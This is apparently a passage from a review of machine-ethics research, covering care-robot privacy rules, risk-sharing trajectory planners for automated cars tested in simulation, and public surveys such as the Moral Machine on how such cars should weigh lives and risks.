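In their version of the curtain rule, the user scores how dressed each kind of clothing makes her feel and sets a threshold for being dressed, such as 0.8. A dress might score 1, a nightgown 0.8, trousers 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1. The robot adds up the scores for different kinds of clothing, so a T-shirt and trousers come to 0.9 and count as dressed, while extra pairs of socks add nothing. This lets each user decide what being undressed means, which suits a rule meant to protect her privacy. But the algorithm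 in the paper adds each distinct score only once, so if a user gave tops and trousers 0.5 each, it would count her as undressed while she was wearing both.

Assadi and Inverardi estimate a user's distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. The robot calculates how well each value fits labels such as "medium" or "high". Fuzzy rules then map combinations of labels to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. The final score is the average of these levels, weighted by how well the user's values fit each rule. In their example, the score is 0.635, above their cut-off of 0.6, so the robot treats the user as highly distressed and opens the curtains even if she is undressed.

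The formula gives a score of 0.635 if 55% of the weight is on medium distress and 45% on high. The cut-off of 0.6 corresponds to only a third of the weight on high. That cut-off may be a good choice, but this time the designers, rather than the user, decide how much distress justifies exposing someone.

The score also becomes a yes or no at the end, so the robot leaves the curtains closed for an undressed user at 0.59 and opens them at 0.61. A degree of truth is different from a probability, so a nightgown score of 0.8 measures how dressed a nightgown makes the user, not the chance that the robot has mistaken a towel for a nightgown. Assadi and Inverardi deliberately model vagueness rather than probability, so the errors in the table above remain.

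The measurements are also a doubtful proxy for distress. Exercise and fever raise the heart rate, and someone can be miserable with normal blood pressure. Assadi and Inverardi worked through one example by calculation and reported no tests with sensors or people, so nobody knows how often a score above 0.6 would match a patient's own account of her distress.

### Preferences that change

A user's preferences can change after designers write the rules for her. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that a machine should keep collecting and revising these preferences while it operates. They use Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which covers what law and safety rules require, and soft ethics, which covers the choices that remain. The machine would treat hard ethics as fixed and negotiate the rest with the people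 it affects.

Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation law limits where it can fly. Within those limits, more flights would produce better data but would also disturb wildlife and intrude on local residents. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, and conservation agencies and residents may disagree about it. The researchers call this "ethical uncertainty". More information won't necessarily remove it, because people can reasonably interpret the same requirement in different ways. Autili and colleagues don't want the machine to reduce everything to one utility score, because they think some of these values have no common measure.

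Designers would then specify how the machine collects preferences, detects conflicts and records its reasons, leaving part of its behaviour open. In a shared hospital room, for example, one patient might want the curtains open while the other wants to sleep, and the robot could look for a time that suits both. Somebody has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and who speaks for people who can't. Autili and colleagues regard these as ethical questions too, and also ask how to stop people from manipulating the feedback. They present a research agenda and say they offer no concrete solution, so there is nothing to test yet.

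Changing the rules while a robot operates may also invalidate the proofs made beforehand. A small change to the rule about people on the floor could bring back the conflict with the smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with the difficulty of knowing when a set of rules is complete enough. Another problem is deciding how often the robot should check that a user still consents, since consent may last for days or weeks while the robot processes its sensor data in fractions of a second. It has to ask often enough to avoid acting on a permission she has withdrawn, but not so often that it annoys her.

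Calinescu and colleagues also warn that lawyers and ethicists may write rules that engineers can't implement, and that engineers may misunderstand a rule's purpose. They recommend cancelling a project if the people involved can't agree on the rules or can't build an ability that the rules require, and they consider such a cancellation a good outcome. The rules for the robot with the curtains require it to recognise high distress, and none of these studies tested that ability on a patient.

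## Simulations of automated driving that share out risk

When researchers tested the care robot's rules, a program specified which conditions were true. An automated car's planner, the software that chooses its path, instead has to estimate where everyone else on the road is going and act on that estimate within a fraction of a second. Every path puts some risk on the car's passengers and some on the people around it, so whoever writes the planner also decides how to share out the risk. Engineers have written such decisions as formulas and tested them in simulated traffic.

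### From trolley problems to risk management

The best-known question about the ethics of automated cars is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the car version, a child runs into the road just before a tunnel. The car can't stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger.

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, accepts that such cases can expose a bad rule. For example, a car told to maximise safety would always hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which many people would find unfair. But critics can easily dismiss the tunnel case, because it offers only two options with certain results and hardly any driver will ever face it. Goodall prefers to look at ordinary driving, where a car has to choose its position in the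 lane, how much room to give a pedestrian and how closely to follow the vehicle in front. Each choice carries a slight risk, and when software makes it the same way every time, a slight imbalance in risk leads to a difference in actual crashes.

For these choices, risk management multiplies how bad each event would be by its probability, much like the expected-cost calculation for the fall alarm. Goodall takes an example from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane to see better. The patent assigns a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03% to being hit from behind, for a penalty of 3. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. If the car plans to turn right at the light, moving left adds a penalty of 50. On this scale, interfering with the car's right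 turn is as bad as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Goodall notes that the numbers are only examples. Anyone who objects to them can see which one to change, and he counts this transparency among the method's main advantages.

The method also always recommends an action and accounts for how likely that action is to work. Gerdes and Thornton proposed a car that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall points out that such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, when it could have braked and had a much milder collision.

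None of this shows the engineer what the magnitudes should be. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) had already written the sum as a formula and called the severity of each outcome the morally hardest part to calculate.

A European Commission expert group took a similar view of dilemmas in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), which makes 20 recommendations on subjects from open-road testing to privacy and compensation for victims. The group treats a dilemma as a limit case of risk management, partly because nobody can say exactly when managing risk stops and the dilemma begins. It would by default accept what a car does in an unavoidable crash, without prescribing whom the car should hit, if the car had shared out risk properly in the events leading up to the crash, complied with the group's other principles,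 and missed no reasonable chance to prevent the dilemma.

For Bonnefon and colleagues, sharing out risk properly includes correcting existing inequalities. If cyclists' share of road deaths is much larger than their share of the time people spend on the road, regulators could require manufacturers to show that their cars reduce this disparity, perhaps by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow such measures only if the car can recognise cyclists reliably and the total harm to any other group does not rise above its current level. In its response, *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council welcomed the report but wanted a stronger stance on the baseline of safety for automated vehicles.

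### How the Munich planner estimates risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this kind of advice into software and published the code. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* carried the final version of the paper in 2023. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. It samples many trajectories that the car could follow from its present position, and estimates the risk that each one puts on every road user.
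2. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. A trajectory drops out of the top level if, for instance, it exceeds a set limit on risk.
3. It takes the highest level that contains any trajectories and calculates a cost for each trajectory in it.
4. It starts the car along the cheapest one, and plans again at the next time step.

The first step uses the learned model, a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. The planner uses these predictions and the shapes of the road users to calculate the probability p of a collision at each moment. Because the network predicts outcomes, engineers can check it against where people actually went.

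The planner also needs the harm H that a collision would do to each party. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, colliding at an angle α, it first estimates how sharply the crash would change A's velocity:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

It then converts that change into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1 Δv − c_area))

The mass ratio in the first formula greatly affects the result for cyclists. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle, her velocity changes by 94% of the speed at which they meet, and the car's by 6%.

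The constants in the second formula come from US crash reports. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate curves for people in vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. They matched H to the probability of an injury of grade 3 (serious) or above on a standard medical scale. They made ethical choices here too. They left out property damage, age and sex, although age and sex affect who survives a crash. They also didn't rank death above lifelong disability, because they didn't want to settle that question in general, so all injuries of grade 3 or above count the same.

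Risk is p × H, so a risk of 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of a serious injury. For each road user, the planner keeps only the highest risk along the trajectory. This is a simple way to avoid treating the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments as independent, which they aren't. But a path that keeps the car dangerously close to the cyclist for three seconds can get the same score as one that does so for an instant.

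### Four terms and an invented overtaking

The cost of a valid trajectory is the sum of its costs for risk, comfort and mobility, where mobility means reaching the destination quickly. If no trajectory is valid, only the risk cost counts. Geisslinger and colleagues build the risk cost from four principles:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

In the 2022 text, the last term of this equation reads w_B J_B, which would cancel the first. The accompanying explanation makes clear that it is a misprint for the responsibility term, w_B J_R. Each w is a weight, and the J terms are as follows:

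- J_B, the Bayes term, is the average risk over all road users.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the worst-off or "maximin" term, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R, the responsibility term, adds up each person's risk multiplied by a number from 0 to just under 1 for how far that person is responsible for it.

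In 2021, Geisslinger and co-workers had proposed a cost function with the first three principles.

As an invented example, suppose a car can pass a cyclist on path A, or on path B, which gives her more room but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. (To keep the arithmetic short, the oncoming drivers' own risk is left out.)

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.01 | 0.03 |
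| Risk to the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.030 | 0.0325 |
| Difference in risk (J_E) | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.070 | 0.0375 |

Path A has the lower average risk, because B adds slightly more risk to the passenger than it takes off the cyclist. B does better on the equality term, and with equal weights the planner chooses B by a wide margin. It would choose A only if the average had more than 14 times the weight of equality.

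The equality term has a drawback that philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a third path leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.05 and raises the passenger's to 0.05. Its average is 0.05 and its difference is 0, so its sum is 0.05, lower than path A's 0.07. With these weights, the planner would prefer this path to path A, even though it multiplies the passenger's risk by five without making the cyclist any safer.

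The worst-off term can reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose the cyclist's risk of 0.05 on path A is a 10% chance of a crash with harm 0.5, while her risk of 0.035 on path B is a 5% chance of a crash with harm 0.7, because the car would be going faster. If these are the greatest harms on each path and γ is 1, adding them to the sums gives 0.57 for A and about 0.74 for B, so the car now takes A. The term is so large because, unlike the others, it isn't multiplied by a probability. Raising γ shrinks it, so this seemingly technical setting can decide which path the car takes. In this example, whole-number values up to 9 favour path A and higher ones favour path B.

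The planner gives a road user's risk less weight in the average if that person would be partly responsible for the collision. It calculates which positions each road user could reach while obeying traffic law, and counts a person as partly responsible if the collision would happen outside that area. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility, because their vehicles' mass and speed endanger others, and a driver who would run into someone from behind carries more. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this will also discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. They leave the size of each reduction to later research.

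They also say that the discount can never make the planner seek to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. This holds only if both terms are divided by the number of road users, but the printed formulas divide only J_B. With two people, J_B counts half of the cyclist's risk. A responsibility of 0.6 would then subtract more than J_B had added, and the two terms together would reward the planner for endangering her.

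### Maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger and colleagues call the limit in the second step the maximum acceptable risk. If it were 0.04 for each road user in the example, path A would be invalid because the cyclist's risk is 0.05, and the car would take path B or stay behind her.

Unlike the strict limits on the ward, this limit can be exceeded when no trajectory satisfies it. The planner then drops to the next validity level and chooses the trajectory with the lowest risk cost. A car that refused all risk would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

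Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the limit. They observe that speed limits and rules on safe distances already balance risk against the flow of traffic without putting a number on the risk, and they want society to debate how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), also from the Technical University of Munich, is by its own account the first attempt to quantify an acceptable level of risk. It compares automated cars with other types of transport and borrows its risk-benefit approach from the approval of medicines. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower limits reduced risk, which is some evidence that the limit works as a control, but the simulations can't show where to set it. The planner also applies the limit to one manoeuvre at a time, so small risks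 can still add up over a journey.

### What happened in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some came from recordings of real traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous. Geisslinger's team compared an ethical algorithm, which used the risk cost above, with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

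Most risks were close to zero under all three algorithms, so the comparison covers the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both algorithms that considered risk did better than the standard one for everybody. The automated car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other people faced less, especially vulnerable road users such as cyclists and pedestrians. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk onto the automated car that reduced the risk to vulnerable road users by more than it increased the car's. Vulnerable road users still faced the highest risk because a crash hurts them most.

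This shows that the formula does what its designers intended, but it is weak evidence that anybody would be safer. The ethical planner chose its trajectories using the same kind of risk estimate that the researchers then used to score it, so it should score low if the program works. Adding up the harm in the simulated crashes is a harder test. By that measure, the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to other road users, and the advantage for vulnerable people mostly disappeared. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the gap between estimated risk and simulated harm to unavoidable errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The planner also favours trajectories whose risk the network has underestimated, which may have contributed.

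The Munich Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), which supported the research financially, reports the lower risk for vulnerable road users in its summary of the study but omits the finding that harm was similar.

The test also didn't cover the whole formula. Geisslinger and colleagues left out the responsibility term, which is meant to make pedestrians behave more carefully, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. They gave the three remaining terms equal weights as an example, not as a recommendation. They considered uncertainty only in the predicted paths of other road users, not errors by the car's sensors and controls.

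In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) later compared the planner with their own version of it in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. They improved the prediction network to give more weight to the most relevant parts of each road user's past movements, and added a "utility" term to the cost function.

| | Original planner | Wei and Wang's version |
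|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the automated car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to all other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to vulnerable road users, included in the row above | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19%, while harm to vulnerable road users rose by 11%. Wei and Wang suggest that they gave the utility term too much weight. That is plausible, because when the car faces more than one other road user, the term as printed adds the total risk to the cost again, and total risk can fall even as one group's risk rises. But a single crash can do up to 1 unit of harm to a person, so one extra crash could account for the whole rise of 0.34. Wei and Wang also changed the network and the cost function together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better prediction and how much from different ethics.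 They didn't run a selfish planner, so their study doesn't test the comparison for which the original is best known.

### An agent that learns to limit risk

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) apply the same principles to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Their agent, EthicAR, chooses a target speed, a target position across the road and how long to take getting there. Ordinary control software then plans a smooth path and steers. The agent earns rewards for progress, keeping to the desired speed and arriving, and penalties for jerky driving and collisions.

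Ethical cost is separate from the reward. In ethical mode, the cost combines the average, equality and worst-off terms with equal weights, using the Munich harm formula. In selfish mode, it counts only risk to the agent's own car. The agent is trained to maximize the reward while keeping the total cost under a limit, which Li and Okhrin set at 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0.

High-risk moments are rare in recorded traffic, so an agent that learns equally from all its experiences gets little practice at them. Li and Okhrin had their agent replay the experiences from which it still had most to learn, judged by the errors in its predictions of reward and cost. They also gave it a memory of recent time steps. They trained it in a simulator on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, a set of traffic recordings from six US cities, and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risks, each followed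 by its spread.

| Agent | Cost limit | Risk to its own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with no ethical cost | None | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.398 ± 0.177 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 ± 0.023 | 0.157 ± 0.131 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 ± 0.017 | 0.088 ± 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 ± 0.011 | 0.119 ± 0.116 |
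| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.099 ± 0.076 |

Both modes reduced the risk to other people by at least 60% compared with the standard agent. The selfish agent presumably did so because avoiding crashes to protect itself also kept it from hitting other people. In one scenario, a cyclist rode ahead of the car on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard agent tried to squeeze past, while the ethical agent stayed behind.

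On average, the ethical agent put less risk on others than the selfish agent did at every cost limit, but the ranges overlap widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any single scenario. Li and Okhrin note that the ethical agent's own car also faced less risk at the two stricter limits, and they conclude that protecting others protects the car too. At a limit of 1.0, however, the selfish agent's car faced less risk.

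The results at the stricter limits may simply reflect how cost was limited and calculated. Once an agent's cost falls below the limit, the agent has no incentive from the cost to reduce it further, so the selfish agent wasn't trained to make its car as safe as possible. The ethical cost also includes the worst-off term, which ignores probability, so a limit of 0.6 was probably harder to meet in ethical mode. A selfish agent with a limit that was equally hard to meet might have protected its car just as well.

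An ethical cost doesn't help much if the agent fails to learn from it. Li and Okhrin trained one version without the special replay and another without the memory. In five of six comparisons using these versions, the agent put more risk on other people in ethical mode than in selfish mode.

The risk figures also need careful reading, because they rely partly on information that a car on a real road wouldn't have. Li and Okhrin used a neural network to predict the paths of vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists they took the paths followed in the recordings and added random noise. The agent didn't receive these paths as input while driving, but they shaped the costs from which it learned. The results therefore don't show how well the method would protect pedestrians and cyclists if it had to rely on learned predictions of their movements, which Li and Okhrin leave to future work. They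 also assumed that the car perceives everything around it reliably.

Their collision probability is actually a score for closeness. It is zero unless the outlines of the car and the other road user overlap when both follow their expected paths. A cyclist whose most likely path just clears the car therefore counts as facing no risk, even if a small wobble would cause a collision. If the outlines overlap, the score is e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the car and the other person's predicted position, divided by the spread of the prediction. At a D of 2, the score is 14%. If the prediction becomes twice as uncertain, D falls to 1 and the score rises to 61%, although the true chance of a collision might hardly change. The score can still be useful for training because it rises as the car gets closer, but the 0.071 in the table doesn't mean a 7.1% chance of serious injury.

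### Objections to sharing out risk

One of Goodall's objections to his own proposal concerns another patent, in which a car drives in the middle lane between a large truck and a small car. Hitting the small car would do less damage, so the automated car moves towards it. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, and nobody would have asked either group. If small cars belong mostly to people with low incomes, the software shifts risk onto poorer people, even though it has no information about income. An equality term wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it compares only the people near the car at that moment. The EU experts' test, which compares harm with time on the road for whole categories of people, could reveal it if somebody kept the statistics by type of car.

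Goodall also doubts that risk should count in proportion to probability. In a simple sum, a 50% risk of death for one person equals a 1% risk for each of fifty people. Most people would do much more to save the one person, as they do for trapped miners. Goodall suggests making the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. That would change many of the planner's choices, and somebody would have to decide how steep the rise should be.

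The choice of risk measure matters even when everyone agrees about the harms. Suppose one path has a 0.05% chance of a crash with harm 1, and another has a 1% chance of a crash with harm 0.2. The first path has the lower expected harm, 0.0005 against 0.002, but a planner that compares worst cases would choose the second. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) works through choices like this for a car that must avoid collisions and keep to its lane. It finds that no trajectory is best under every measure, and that the ranking also depends on how much risk counts as acceptable. The paper also proposes a formal way to explain to regulators why a car chose a particular path.

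Planners may also leave out risks that the automated car creates between other people. If the car brakes hard for a cyclist, the driver behind might swerve into a motorcyclist, and a risk total that includes only collisions with the automated car would omit that crash. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) uses 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway driving to examine how different perspectives on risk affect the car's behaviour and the overall risk in traffic.

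The planner doesn't fully resolve the trolley problem. Suppose the Munich planner faces the tunnel, where braking is certain to cause the child a harm of 0.9 and swerving is certain to cause the passenger the same harm. Either way, the average risk is 0.45, and the difference in risk and the greatest harm are both 0.9, so the three terms that Geisslinger and colleagues tested are tied. The decision then depends on the responsibility term, which they didn't test. If the planner assigns more responsibility to the child for running into the road than to the car for being heavy and fast, the car will hit the child. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software can't judge responsibility well, since it can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. Many parents wouldn't accept the result, though the EU experts might if the car had driven properly up to that point.

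### Road tests

In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced that it would test the software on the street with a research vehicle called EDGAR. Until then, it had validated the software only in simulation. Wei and Wang also planned real-world experiments. Li and Okhrin's results two years later also came from a simulator.

Driving on real roads would test what these studies assumed or simplified, such as perception and how people react to the car. Finding out whether the planner had changed who gets hurt would take much longer. Goodall's 2014 paper cites a calculation that an automated car would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash or human help before anyone could be 99% confident that it crashes less often than a human driver. For fatal crashes alone, the figure is 300 million miles. Showing that a planner had moved risk from cyclists to its own passengers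 would probably take even more driving, because crashes with cyclists are only a small part of the total.

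## Surveys and experiments on who should set the weights

Enough driving data could show whether a planner shifts risk from cyclists to its own passengers, but couldn't settle whether that shift is right. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted their terms equally only as an example and left the acceptable level of risk to public debate. Since 2015, researchers have asked members of the public how automated cars should behave, and the answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

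### The car people praise and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents, who were paid 25 cents each. In one survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how to program the car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval was 23%.

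When people imagined riding with a family member, they still rated the sacrifice as moral, on average, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like other people to have the self-sacrificing car but would like to ride in the protective one themselves.

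Governments usually solve such dilemmas with laws, such as vaccination requirements for schoolchildren, but most respondents didn't want a law for self-driving cars. Even when the law would make cars sacrifice one person to save ten, average agreement was about 40 out of 100. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring automated cars to minimise casualties could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed their adoption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and that automated cars would kill 100 if they protected their passengers and 95 if they minimised casualties. If the law delayed the switch to automated cars by one year, it would cause 900 extra deaths. It would then prevent five deaths a year, so it would take 180 years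 to make up for the delay.

This argument relies on what people said about a product they couldn't yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap reflects early opinion on a new issue and may not last, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against early conclusions from surveys like theirs. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to take weights from public opinion, because the same people would give a designer one set of weights as citizens and another as customers.

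### Forty million choices about who dies

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan later helped build the Moral Machine, a game-like website that opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a car that was about to kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report that more than 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the site.

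Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the software drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, with two for each of six contrasts (number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, and humans against pets). It also randomised whether one group was inside the car, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whom the car would kill if it stayed on course. This let the researchers estimate nine preferences at once. An ordinary survey would have been far too small to do this.

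The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Awad and colleagues measure each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age the difference was 0.49, so respondents choosing between a young group and an old one saved the young about 75% of the time.

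The difference of 0.49 does not show that three-quarters of people favour the young, because it would also arise if 49% of visitors always saved the younger group and the other 51% ignored age. Visitors who thought age shouldn't count had no button for saying so, and could only choose on other grounds and let their choices average out.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents and grouped them by the similarity of their answers. Three clusters emerged:

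- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had a stronger preference for the young, for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

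Some of the differences correlate with national conditions. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, people favoured high-status characters more strongly. A manufacturer that copied local preferences would therefore give high-status pedestrians the most extra protection in the places where they already have the most advantages.

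Official rules already differ from the public's answers. In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving said that cars should put human life before animal life, and most visitors to the Moral Machine would agree. But the commission also prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, while visitors tended to favor sparing the young. Awad and colleagues don't claim that governments must follow public opinion on this, but they think a government with such a rule should be ready to explain it if a car sacrifices a child.

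The sample was very large but self-selected, so it may not represent any country. Awad and colleagues think it resembles the technically minded people who are likely to use automated cars first. That makes it useful for predicting sales, but it leaves out many of the other people who will encounter those cars on the road. The data gain some support from the finding that respondents in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to those of Americans.

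The scenarios are a bigger problem for anyone writing a planner, because every death in them was certain and the car always knew who was a child and who was a doctor. Goodall grants that dilemmas like these are useful for classifying public reactions. But a planner's designer needs to know how much extra risk to a passenger is acceptable in exchange for a small reduction in risk to a cyclist, and choices between certain deaths don't provide that information, however many people make them.

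### Small risks instead of certain deaths

People's answers change when they are told the risk. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments that asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice also depended on the perceived risk of injury.

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany to position an automated car in traffic instead of resolving a dilemma. Each person saw a picture of the car driving between two other vehicles and placed it at one of 99 positions from left to right. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. It was least likely when the car was in the middle, and red bars showed how the risk on each side changed as the car moved.

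Participants left the automated car in the middle when the vehicles on either side each held one person. When one vehicle held more people, they moved the car away from it by about two positions for each extra person, or roughly nine positions when one vehicle held five people and the other held one. If they had only wanted to avoid collisions, they would have left the car in the middle in every case.

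Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of hitting each vehicle is 1 in a million when driving in the middle, and that moving towards the lone driver doubles his risk and halves the risk to the other five. The chance of any collision rises from 2 to 2.5 in a million, but the expected number of deaths among the other road users falls from 6 to 4.5 per million such drives. A planner that gave equality a lot of weight would stay in the middle, because moving would leave the lone driver with four times the risk of each of the others.

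Anyone inside the automated car would also face the higher risk of 2.5 in a million. Some participants were asked to imagine being that passenger, and they positioned the car much as participants shown an empty car did. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92% knew that the middle was the safest place for the passenger, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death. They compare this with rescuing a child from a burning building, which more people would attempt if they had a chance of surviving.

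Krügel and Uhl suggest that this may ease the social dilemma. That is plausible, but they asked where the car should drive, which is a moral question. People in the earlier surveys were also willing to sacrifice themselves when they answered a moral question, but not when researchers asked what they would buy. Nobody in the German study had to buy anything. Krügel and Uhl propose a better test, in which participants would lose real money whenever "their" car crashed.

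People also left slightly more room for a cyclist than for a driver alone in a car, although the difference could easily have been due to chance. The cyclist was no more vulnerable than the driver, since every collision was fatal. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a cyclist might deserve the extra room because she puts other people at less risk.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, report a later experiment with almost 11,000 participants in eight countries. They found that preferences about risk were strikingly similar across cultures, and that the vast majority of people in every country did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. This agreement looks like a better basis for a common rule than the Moral Machine's three clusters. The two findings are compatible, since people could agree about how to distribute small risks and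 still disagree about whether a child's life should count for more.

Even so, agreement on the direction isn't enough for a designer to work out how far the car should move. The distance that minimises expected deaths depends on how quickly the risk changes as the car moves. The participants in Germany responded to one particular relationship between risk and distance, which the researchers built into the picture and showed with red bars. On a real road, the risk could rise faster or more slowly, so moving nine positions might be too far or not far enough, even by the participants' own values.

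### How safe the car has to be

A regulator also has to decide how safe an automated car must be before it can drive on public roads. In surveys, Shariff and co-workers found that many people would want the car to be far safer than a human driver before they switched, partly because people tend to think they drive better than average. If a woman believes she crashes half as often as the average driver, a car that crashes 40% less often than average seems more dangerous to her than driving herself. If she is actually an average driver, switching would cut her risk of crashing by 40%.

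That is a reason not to copy the public's figure straight into a regulation. A higher standard also keeps human drivers on the road longer, and they go on having crashes in the meantime. But people may have good reasons for wanting more than a lower total number of crashes. For example, they can choose how carefully they drive, but not how carefully a self-driving car does.

A single figure for overall safety can also hide who gets hurt. Suppose automated cars cut a city's total road deaths from 100 a year to 80, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. The cars would pass a test based on total deaths, but pedestrians could reasonably object. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe car must be at least as safe as human drivers in comparable conditions, and must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid driving in ways that would count as negligent, and meet industry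 standards.

The law mostly leaves open how much risk is acceptable. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN and EU rules for approving automated cars require the "absence of unreasonable risk". The German regulation is inconsistent, sometimes requiring this and sometimes the complete absence of risk, which no car could achieve. Someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable, and people will disagree.

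### Three ways to handle disagreement

Robinson (2023) explains in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* why moral disagreement is harder to deal with than other kinds. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. There is no such fact to find when Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, so they need a compromise. A moral disagreement might call for treating opinions as evidence, finding a compromise, or applying a moral theory whatever the parties think.

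The three approaches can give a hospital ward different thresholds. Suppose three members of a five-person board think that missing a fall is 9 times as bad as an unwanted call, and the other two think it is 49 times as bad. By the usual formula, the robot should call at a predicted risk of 10% on the majority's view and 2% on the minority's. If a patient's predicted risk is 8%, the robot would call only under the minority's threshold.

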